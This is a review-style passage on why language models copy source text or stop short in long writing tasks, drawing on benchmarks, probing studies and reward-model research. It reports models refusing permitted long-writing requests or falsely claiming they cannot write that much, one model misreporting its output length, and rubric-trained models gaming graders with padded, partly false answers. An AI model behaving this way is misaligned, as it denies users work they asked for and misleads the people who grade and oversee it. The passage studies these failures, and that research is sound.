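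If answer A scores higher than answer B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.3 points multiplies the odds by about 20, and a lead of one point multiplies them by about 22,000. The reason A scored higher does not affect the multiplier. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so this idealised training can only reweight answers the starting model could already write.

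Real training doesn't match the formula exactly. Ziegler and colleagues compared their results with the formula in a test where they knew the true reward, a measure of how positive a text sounded. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the model was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Adjusting a network's parameters also changes the probabilities of many answers together, whereas the formula sets each one separately.

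### How a reward for truth can teach copying

An invented example shows how training can increase copying even when the reward doesn't measure copying. Suppose a base model answers questions about a set of notes. It copies the whole answer from the notes 5% of the time and otherwise writes an entirely new one. A copied sentence is true with probability 0.95 and a new sentence with probability 0.60. An answer of $k$ sentences earns a reward of 1 if every sentence is true and 0 otherwise.

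Under strong optimisation, which means a very small $\beta$, false answers all but disappear and true ones keep their original proportions. The share of copied answers becomes

$$\frac{0.05\times0.95^k}{0.05\times0.95^k+0.95\times0.60^k}.$$

This is 0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.57), or about 8%, for answers of one sentence, 17% for three sentences, and 84% for ten. Each extra sentence multiplies the odds in favour of copying by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so ten sentences multiply them by about 99.

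Copying also depends on the strength of the optimisation. With ten sentences, it reaches about 10% when $\beta$ is 1, 71% when $\beta$ is 0.2 and 84% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Now suppose the model's new sentences are also true 95% of the time. Copied and new answers earn the reward equally often, and copying goes back to 5% at every length. The 84% copying rate therefore comes from a learned incentive by the definition above, because reward raised it from 5%, but reward had this effect only because the model was bad at writing long, true answers. Both accounts are correct about this model, and the summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 resemble it.

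The result is different if the reward directly favours copying, perhaps because a grader likes the wording of the notes. The table shows the share of copied answers after training with a bonus of 0.3 for any copied answer and $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Accuracy of new sentences | Bonus for copying | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | none | 8% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.95 | none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
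| 1.00 | none | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 63% | 81% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 1.00 | 0.3 | 50% | 48% | 39% |

With the bonus, better writing no longer eliminates copying. Even a model whose new sentences are always true copies 39% of its ten-sentence answers, and stronger optimisation would push that share towards 100%. Better writing could return copying to its starting level only if new answers outscored copied ones by enough to cancel the bonus, but the model's accuracy here is already perfect.

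One of the example's two assumptions is that each answer is wholly copied or wholly new. If the model instead switched at random between copying and writing new sentences, copying would rise to 8% of sentences and stay there whatever the length. A real model is probably somewhere in between, because copying one sentence of a passage makes the next sentence of that passage more likely.

The other assumption is that training can make the true new answers more probable without doing the same for the false ones. A model that can't distinguish its true new sentences from its false ones can learn only how often to copy and how often to write, so the formula applies to the average reward of each. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and no bonus, copying rises to 64% for one sentence and 95% for ten. The 84% may therefore be an underestimate for a model that is poor at detecting its own errors. Here too, raising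 the accuracy of new sentences to 0.95 brings copying back to 5%.

### PropMe: reproduction with and without an attack

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures both a model's capability to reproduce its training data and its propensity to do so. The paper's framework, PropMe, runs the same model on five kinds of input. One is an attack, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a document from its training data to continue. The other four are an empty prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, and a sentence from an unseen source that resembles the training data.

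An everyday sentence can accidentally become an attack if it is in the training data, so the researchers removed every sentence that was. For OLMo 3, this meant removing 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. They tested three base models with public training data: OLMo 3 32B, a smaller model called Comma, and DFM Decoder, which is Comma with further training on mostly Danish text. For each kind of input, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and searched the training corpus for matches. They checked DFM Decoder's outputs against both an English and a Danish corpus, making four pairs of model and corpus.

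Their propensity score compares the amount of reproduction without an attack, $f_p$, with the amount under attack, $f_c$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{f_p}{f_p+f_c}.$$

A score of 0 means that the model never reproduced training data without an attack, and 0.5 means that the attack made no difference. Above 0.5, the model reproduced more without the attack than with it. The score is a ratio, so a model that goes from 0.2% to 0.4% under attack gets the same 0.33 as one that goes from 20% to 40%. Barmina and colleagues therefore always report the two amounts alongside the score.

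After sentence prompts, the models reproduced much less of their training data than under attack. Their scores for near-verbatim reproduction ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. A run of at least 50 tokens from the training data appeared in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs after an everyday sentence, 1.4% to 2.8% after a sentence resembling that data, and 9.0% to 13.6% under attack.

With an empty prompt, by contrast, the models in three of the four pairs reproduced about as much as under attack, or more. OLMo 3 reproduced the most, with copied runs of 50 tokens or more in 41.4% of its unprompted outputs, for a score of 0.82 on that measure. Much of this was boilerplate. Of 100 matching outputs that the researchers inspected, 72 were coding exercises or code. But repeated boilerplate doesn't explain all the copying, because 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs reproduced passages that occur only once in its corpus,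 against 5.1% under attack.

The attack was meant to show what the models can reproduce, but an empty prompt sometimes extracted more, so failure under one attack is weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model's propensity to copy also depends on the kind of input, so a low rate on everyday sentences doesn't establish a low rate on requests for a report with forty pages of notes attached. The researchers also warn against applying their results to post-trained models, which they didn't test.

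PropMe's main limitation for the dispute about long-form writing is that it tests the ability to copy, which nobody doubts language models have. The dispute is over whether a model that copies could have written something new, and a high PropMe score is compatible with either answer.

The same design could be reversed to test whether a model can write original reports. The two amounts would then be the share of reports that are both original and sound after an ordinary request, and the share under the best prompt that researchers can find. If those shares are 10% and 80%, the score is 0.11, and the model has an ability that it seldom shows. If the best prompt raises the share only from 10% to 12%, the score is 0.45, and the model looks unable, at least until someone finds a better prompt.

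## The argument that models cannot sustain long original text

The capability account rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Writing a long original text takes planning and a running memory of what the text has already said.
2. Language models do both less well as the text gets longer.
3. Copying takes less of either.
4. So when a writing task is too long for a model, the model copies.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the other three claims alone, because a model that struggles to sustain original text could also stop, refuse, ramble or contradict itself. The argument therefore needs evidence that struggling models tend to copy, and this is its weakest point.

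### How performance falls with length

In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for documents of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a year of diary entries or a floor-by-floor design for a skyscraper. The prompt specified some of the contents. One skyscraper design had to include a gym on the 34th floor, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th.

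At the shorter length, the most successful model, GPT-4o mini, wrote 97% of the required parts, such as floors or diary entries, but followed only 33% of the specific instructions. Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the parts at the shorter length and 66% at the longer one. Models followed the early instructions fairly well, began to slip after about 4,000 tokens, and got worse towards 16,000. Since the user supplies much of the plan in this benchmark, these failures are better evidence about how well models keep track of instructions than about how well they plan.

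*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline at shorter lengths. It set seven tasks, including a biography based on a list of facts, a sales report and a news article, and asked for 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
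| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 34.8 | 27.1 | 20.3 |

These scores exaggerate the effect of length itself, because the longer versions are also harder, with more facts to include, more records to analyse or more lines of code to repair. The scoring is also severe, because it combines the measures for each task with a harmonic mean. A model that gets 90% on one measure and 10% on another scores 18%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give.

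Four of the seven tasks don't involve writing prose: fixing code, building a dictionary, simulating a simple machine and putting shuffled paragraphs in order. On the biographies, the three leading models averaged 86% to 89% across all lengths. On the news articles, which had to follow a detailed style guide, they averaged 24% to 31%. Models of that generation could evidently work a long list of facts into continuous prose, but they had much more trouble applying many rules at once.

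Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested a simpler kind of tracking, which is knowing how much one has written. They asked 26 models for texts of ten set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words. If $d$ is the difference between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length, the score for an exact-length request is

$$100\,e^{5d}\ \text{ if } d<0, \qquad 100\,e^{-2d}\ \text{ if } d\ge 0.$$

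A text scores 61 if it is 10% too short, 8 if it is half the requested length, and 37 if it is 50% too long. On these requests, 23 of the 26 models averaged less than 60 across the ten lengths. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40.

The researchers also had models report how many words they had written. Models typically wrote too much when asked for a short text and understated its length, but wrote too little when asked for a long one and overstated its length. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number even when its text was a different length.

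A model that has written 1,500 words but estimates 5,000 may well stop too soon, but miscounting words doesn't mean it has forgotten its argument. Few novelists know their word count without checking, and that doesn't make them repeat earlier chapters.

All three benchmarks show that models from 2024 and early 2025 did worse on longer texts, but not that the decline was unavoidable. Wu and colleagues suspect limits in how the networks use earlier text, but they also point out that most examples used for instruction training are under 200 tokens long. *LongWriter* gave a similar explanation for short answers.

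### Short answers from models that can write more

A short answer is weak evidence of inability, because models sometimes stop when they could continue. Zhang and colleagues found that some models were poor at writing long text, while others used what the paper calls "lazy strategies", meaning they stopped early, refused, or falsely said they couldn't write that much. These strategies became much more common when the request exceeded 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they averaged more than 10% of answers.

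The clearest case is o3-mini, which had the best overall length score of the 26 models. A language model graded o3-mini's answers for relevance on a ten-point scale, giving them 8.6 at 4,096 words and 3.9 at 8,192. The drop came largely from refusals, which the researchers tentatively attribute to o3-mini's safety training.

In another test, they asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly a model's output limit if that was lower, and discarded repetitive outputs. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target even in the longest tenth of their outputs. Most of the others stopped far short of the maximum length their developers advertise. GPT-4o also stopped short in LongGenBench, where it recognised that the full answer would be long and gave a few sample entries instead.

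In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models' difficulty with long text begins mostly in pretraining, perhaps because the data contain too few long documents. They add that post-training, which teaches models when to stop and when to refuse, may make it worse. But the problem also appeared in four base models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and no post-training. Given worked examples and a request for 8,192 words, these models averaged between 567 and 1,090 words. They refused outright in 1.5% to 4.0% of cases, and in another 2.4% to 18.1% they refused but made some attempt. Their post-trained versions did better at this length.

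There are two reasons for caution about this conclusion. If the worked examples were short, the base models may have imitated their length. Web text also now includes many chatbot answers, so a base model may have learned to refuse from the answers of models that had been post-trained. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute every early stop to rewards in a model's own post-training.

A further experiment suggests that some models could write much more than they did. The researchers drew up outlines resembling a book's table of contents, and had four models use them to refine their prompts before trying to write 8,192 words. The tasks came from the benchmark's creative category, which includes novels, academic papers and technical reports. With the outlines, GPT-4o mini's average error in length fell from 85% to 16%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 68% to 9%.

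As with LongWriter's subtasks, the outlines may have done the planning for the models. But a long table of contents also clearly shows that the user wants a long text, so it may have led the models to attempt more without improving their ability. The length score can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't measure whether the extra pages were original.

### Whether models plan ahead

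When a model starts writing without an outline, any plan must be in its internal activity, and researchers have looked for such plans mostly in short rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses the example of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that ends with it.

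*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word in advance and that representation influences the words leading up to it. The paper cites Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".

Other models may carry information about a coming word without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict later words from a model's internal activity. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme far more accurately, even though the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average.

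To test whether the models relied on this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did. Those two models drew on the last word of the first line throughout, which is closer to improvising.

The signs of planning are fainter for longer stretches of text. *ParaScopes* (2025) examined the activity of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, at the breaks between paragraphs. It found an amount of information about the next paragraph comparable to what looking 5 to 10 tokens ahead would give, and only weak evidence of anything like an outline. The activity changed sharply at the paragraph break, as if the model planned each paragraph only when it reached it.

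*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how far ahead a model encodes its own plot. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, and another model marked the main events and whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes could predict the types of at least four upcoming events more accurately than predictions based only on how often each type occurred overall.

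That may not be evidence of a plot outline, because a story's existing text also gives clues about what will happen. A character who has just discovered a betrayal, for example, will probably confront someone. When Jung and colleagues compared the probes with programs that saw only the text so far, the probes were clearly better at predicting the next event but no better at predicting later ones. So the models' internal activity may have held little about the later plot that a reader couldn't have guessed. Better probes might find more, and the largest commercial models may differ.

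If models plan only a short way ahead in ordinary prose, that isn't necessarily a fixed limit. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models generating sentences from a formal grammar planned only a few tokens ahead, while models trained to find paths planned further. Most sentences can be written without knowing what the paragraph after next will say, so next-token training may give a model little incentive to plan that far.

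These results support the claim that a model which starts writing immediately has no detailed plan for a long report. They don't show that it can't make one, because a model can write down a plan and then read it. LongWriter-Zero's rating rose so much because the model planned in text before writing. In LongWeave, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, averaged 54.6%, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, averaged 46.6%. Reasoning doesn't reliably help, though. Turning it on raised Qwen3-32B's average from 47.7% to 50.7% but made no real difference to Qwen3-14B's.

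### Whether copying is easier

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce a string exactly, even though copying seems to need no planning because the source supplies every word. The test strings were sequences of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, made from only two distinct symbols, and lists of 200 to 500 measurements that the model had to turn into Python code. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%.

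The researchers chose strings with many internal repeats. In one experiment, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The more repeats they left intact, the more often the models failed. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports that frontier models that copied random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. Qwen3.5 tried three times to copy a string of 300 identical characters. It wrote too many characters in one attempt, too few in another and none in the third.

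Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to copy. A model could copy by position, for instance by looking up the 57th symbol of the source when it is about to write its own 57th symbol. Or it could copy by context, searching the source for the last few symbols it wrote and writing whatever follows them there. Experiments on small networks suggest that models mix the two. Copying by context goes wrong when the same few symbols occur in many places.

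In prose, this is rarely a problem. A phrase such as "the old wall gave way" probably occurs only once in the notes on flood defences, so matching by context will find the right place. The same mechanism could explain how unwanted copying starts. Once a model has written a few words that happen to be in the notes, it can continue with the words that follow them there.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that models make mistakes when they copy ordinary text from contracts, scientific articles and computer code. The strongest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave an exactly correct answer for only 56% of the contracts. But a single wrong character counted as a failure, and the model also had to find the right clause and put it in a set format.

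Small error rates compound in exact copying, as they did in the example of the hundred paragraphs. If errors are independent, a model that copies each token correctly 99.7% of the time will reproduce a 200-token clause perfectly only about 55% of the time. A reader comparing an imperfect version with the source would still call it a copy, and most of the overlap measures described earlier would still detect it. So copying can be an easy way to fill a report even if exact copying is difficult.

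Some details of the study even support the capability account. When a model copied a token correctly, it usually assigned it a much higher probability than any other token. Models also tended to keep copying once they had started, and one of the two common errors was copying past the end of the requested passage.

The study also shows that inferring inability from failure is risky. Light fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of three small models from 45–60% to 82–97%, so they probably already had much of the ability. But Qwen3-8B still failed on the highly repetitive strings after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on that task.

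Assembling a text from scattered fragments is much harder than transcribing one passage. *Frankentexts* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025) gave models a writing prompt and a large collection of unrelated human-written passages, and asked for a story made mostly of verbatim excerpts from them. To do this well, a model has to plan which excerpts to use and how to order them so that the story makes sense. The claim that copying needs less planning is therefore plausible for the third section of the flood report, which follows the notes line by line, but less plausible for a report that combines sentences from forty different pages.

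### What models do when a task is too long

LongGenBench most directly supports the idea that models copy when they struggle. About 45% of its long outputs were significantly repetitive, even though the entries covered different dates or locations and should have varied. However, LongGenBench used greedy decoding, which encourages repetition at any length. Its tasks also called for dozens or hundreds of similar entries, such as the floors of a skyscraper, which a human writer might also have trouble keeping interesting. Penalising repeated tokens during sampling reduced the repetition only slightly, so decoding may not be the whole explanation.

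LIFEBench provides evidence both for and against the claim that models cannot sustain long original text. When several open models wrote more than 8,192 words, the results were consistently poor and often consisted of meaningless repetition. This looping is a breakdown, and it looks very different from a polished section that repeats an earlier one. Other models struggled at the same lengths and stopped writing.

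In LongWeave, repetition was rare. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 outputs from one model, Qwen3-32B, and labelled 1,233 failures. Only 17 of these (1.4%) were redundancy or looping. The most common failure (30%) was following the easy parts of the instructions and ignoring the harder ones. This fits either account, since the model may have been unable to do the hard parts or may have learned that the easy parts were enough.

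The low repetition figure is weak evidence about how much models copy from the prompt, because several of the tasks reward including the supplied facts. An answer that copied those facts would count as a success.

Another of Xiao and colleagues' categories fits the argument more closely. In 210 cases, 17% of the failures, the model never finished reasoning. It often repeated large chunks of the input, much as Fang and colleagues' models did, until it had too little room left for an answer. But this copying was in the model's reasoning, not its final text, and it may have caused the failure rather than resulted from it.

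None of the three benchmarks measured how much of the finished text came from the prompt. To support the argument properly, a study would have to show that a model starts to copy more at about the length where its own writing starts to fail.

### Book-length text and newer models

The longest texts in this research come from *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026), which compares stories by four GPT models with human-written texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each model wrote 100 texts, with average lengths from 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 601,000 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 average is roughly 100,000 words, about the length of a novel.

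The method counts repeated blocks of characters. The word "banana" contains five two-character blocks (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are different, so it has two repeats. Tanaka-Ishii makes this count for blocks of every length $m$ and uses the results to estimate $S_m$, the effective number of different blocks available to the text. One of the two formulas fitted to the estimates is

$$\log_2 S_m \propto m^{\beta}.$$

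A higher $\beta$ means that the text keeps producing new sequences of characters and relies less on ones it has already used.

The average $\beta$ for human texts was about the same at every length. Among the GPT models, the average rose from the oldest to the newest, and GPT-5's was well above the human level. The study also looked at the longest repeated passage in each text. Earlier GPT models tended to produce long, uninformative repeats, but these had largely disappeared in GPT-5, which was similar to human writers on this measure.

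So GPT-5 could write at the length of a novel without falling into verbatim loops, contrary to what a simple version of the capability account would suggest. But low repetition can also be a sign of weakness, since a model that loses track of earlier chapters will neither repeat them nor build on them. Novels return to earlier names, phrases and situations, and Tanaka-Ishii suggests that GPT-5's lower reuse reflects a weaker structure of references to earlier text.

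This measure compares each text only with itself and, like other measures of verbatim reuse, misses retold scenes. The models wrote texts of different lengths, so it is hard to know exactly how much of the change came from better models. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because the human texts did not show a similar trend with length.

LongGenBench, LongWeave and LIFEBench found this decline in models that are now well out of date. Even within those studies, stronger models held up at greater lengths. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored higher at 8,000 tokens than Llama 3.1 8B did at 1,000. Lengths of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens are therefore a poor estimate of where current models begin to fail. Some decline has lasted into 2026, at least on the narrow task of copying repetitive strings, where GPT-5.5 became less accurate as the strings grew.

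## The argument that training rewards cheap, well-structured text

According to the incentive account, graders judge what they can see quickly, such as structure, fluency and apparent accuracy, and seldom check whether a text is original. Reused text does well on all of these and carries little risk of error. Training makes high-scoring text more frequent, so models learn to reuse text and carry the habit over from short training answers to long reports. The account can also explain reports that stop early, because it treats stopping early as another habit that scored well in training.

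Researchers have closely studied what graders prefer, though mostly in answers of a few paragraphs. There is much less evidence that graders reward reused text, and very little that the habit carries over to long reports.

### What graders notice

A well-organised answer may win a comparison because of its organisation or because its content is better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated these explanations by having a language model write two versions of the same answer that differed mainly in one feature. In one example, one version says in a sentence that exercise brings better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, and the other presents them as a numbered list. They tested five features with 100 questions each and compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models with the majority vote of three people.

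The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The human majority usually preferred the list too, disagreeing with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models could have learned the preference from people. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none.

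Models and people differed much more over vagueness. The reward models often scored an answer that made many broad claims higher than one that made a few specific claims, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs.

A preference for length is less uniform. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, but the direction varied. An older model favoured long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. People don't always prefer longer, more formatted answers either. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set entirely from real votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as its rival and had at least as much formatting. Because the set contains only such votes, it doesn't show how common they are.

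Where a fault appears may also matter. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's chatbot comparison website, warns that the early part of an answer can have too much influence on people's votes. If that holds for reports, a fifth section that repeats the second would lose a report fewer votes than a bad introduction would.

None of these studies tested whether graders check for originality. The nearest evidence comes from rubrics, the checklists of weighted criteria that developers use to grade answers with no single correct form. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 medical and science prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check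 whether claims are true or whether something undesirable is absent, and a rule against copying would belong in this group. The researchers suggest this is because rubric writers can list what an answer should include but not every way it could go wrong.

### Familiar wording

A preference for familiar wording would favour copying more directly than a preference for lists would. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a preference for familiar wording in a dataset where people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and measured the probability a base model assigned to each answer. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. When an answer's probability relative to the other answer in its pair went from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above, its chance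 of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model.

In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures don't isolate the effect of familiarity, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable.

Even a small taste for probable text could have a large effect on copying. Suppose the reward for an answer $y$ is its true quality plus $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing $y$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ gives

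$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several answers are equally good, training raises their probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them to add up to 1. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

A hypothetical example shows how this bias could increase copying. A model copies one passage from the notes in 5% of its answers, and otherwise writes one of 1,000 equally likely new answers. All the answers are equally good, and no grader favors copying as such. With no bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and copying stays at 5%. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, copying rises to about 28%, and if $\gamma$ is 2, it rises to about 73%. Copying increases because the copied passage is a single text with a probability of 5%, whereas each new answer has a probability of only 0.095%.

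Real copying is less concentrated, since a model can copy different passages or change a few words, which would weaken the effect. The size of the bias in practice is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate doesn't apply directly.

Model judges may not acquire a preference for predictable text from post-training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so it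 could not rule out growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. Post-training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared.

The models' own stories did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, the post-trained stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. Almost all of that change came with SFT, when the models were imitating example answers, and DPO added nothing to it. So in these two families, familiar-sounding prose came mainly from the examples and not from a grader's preferences. SFT doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can make output less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

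Small models may be too unreliable as judges of originality to be used to reward it. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was more creative, one of the trained judges chose a story with its words shuffled over the original 87% of the time.

### From a grader's taste to a model's habit

If a rubric gives credit for mentioning the collapse of the old wall, a sentence copied from the notes earns it as easily as a new one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also points out that when points are added up, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. For example, a rubric for the flood report might give five points for a well-argued recommendation and one point for each of ten facts in the notes. A report that copies all ten facts and recommends nothing would score 10 out of 15, while a report with a good recommendation and four of the facts would score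 9.

Training pushes models towards points that are easy to earn. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained, on medical and science questions. Three leading language models then compared the starting model's answers with those it gave after medical training with the more reliable of two graders. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

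The problem was worse with GPT-4o mini, the less reliable grader. At each stage of training, the researchers took the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy, according to GPT-4o mini, and measured the share that all three leading models rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65%. In about a fifth of all such errors, across both graders, the grader had accepted text that was on the right general topic but didn't make the required point. A passage copied from the notes could earn credit in the same way.

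But the questions came without notes, so this model had nothing in its prompt to copy. It learned to write long answers full of claims, some of them false, which is another kind of text that is easy to produce. The researchers also describe the link between the one-sided rubrics and the decline in quality as a correlation, since they didn't experiment with changing the balance of the criteria.

Preference training can teach a model features that nobody meant to reward. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) explain that DPO learns any feature that differs systematically between the better and worse answers, including length and phrasing. In their data, about two thirds of the answers marked as worse were factually correct, so those pairs taught the model mainly about style. Standard DPO on this data didn't improve accuracy, but a version designed to cancel out the style differences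 did.

Their own method includes a score that favours source wording. For some questions about a document, they multiply the factual score of the model's answer by a second number. This number depends on how much of the model's answer and of the reference answer is made up of runs of three or more words that also occur in the document. If such runs make up 30% of the reference answer and 10% of the model's, the multiplier is one third. A perfectly accurate answer would then score 0.33, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so training would treat it as wrong and make it less likely.

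Yamamoto and Kawahara added the multiplier to catch generic answers that ignore the document, a sensible aim for question answering. But the multiplier can also penalise a correct answer for being in the model's own words. They didn't measure whether it made their model copy more, so the example shows only how a reward for reuse can get into training by accident.

### What "cheap" can mean

A student who copies saves effort, but most rewards don't penalize a model for effort. Copied and new tokens also take about the same computation, so if copying saves a model anything, it must be something other than effort or computation.

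Some developers penalize long answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model, subtracting 4 or 8 points from its reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change occurred when they repeated the training without the penalty.

A penalty on tokens can therefore change more than length, but it's a poor explanation for copying. It penalizes copied and new tokens equally, so a two-line summary in the model's own words is penalized less than a copied page. It might favour copying indirectly if it also covered the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because planning a new structure takes tokens that transcribing doesn't. An output limit likewise rewards finishing early, since a report that breaks off before its conclusion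 will probably score badly, but it doesn't reward filling the space with copied text.

Many training methods apply a penalty, with weight $\beta$, when a model drifts from its starting point, so text that the starting model already tends to write incurs little penalty. This favors copying only if the starting model already copies often. Suppose it copies in 5% of its answers. Training it to copy every time would incur a penalty of at least $\beta\ln 20$, or about $3\beta$, while training it to write new text every time could incur as little as $0.05\beta$. The penalty can preserve an existing habit of copying, but making occasional copying frequent requires something else, such as graders' preference for familiar text.

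The best-supported meaning of "cheap" is **a lower risk of error**. In the earlier invented example, a reward for truth taught the model to copy, and in a real case, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers rewarded copied summaries. A model could also learn to avoid errors by saying very little. Vague statements are hard to prove wrong, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models often favored vague answers.

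Copying may also go unpenalised because it takes so long to detect. Reading forty pages of notes, at 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, takes more than an hour, and the grader must also read the report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common problems in collecting human judgements, because hurried annotators may fall back on superficial features. The people who annotated *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open preference dataset, gave their reasons in one or two sentences, averaging 215 characters. That is enough to say that an answer is inaccurate or badly organised, but hardly enough to document the source of each copied paragraph.

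Fan and colleagues found that model judges, although they don't get tired, can also miss repetition when they grade a whole report at once. The effort needed to check for copying is therefore a real weakness in grading, but these sources don't measure how often it lets copied text through during training.

### From short answers to long tasks

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) is the study most often relevant to claims of "lazy" models. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model requests with several parts or a set length. The models answered each request twice, once with greedy decoding and once with a higher temperature and an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. The table shows how many words they wrote.

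| Model | Task | Plain request | Told to be exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explain five topics in quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 |
| GPT-4o | List and explain eight problems in AI alignment | 299 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | Write a 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 |
| DeepSeek | Explain five topics in quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 |
| DeepSeek | Write a 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 |

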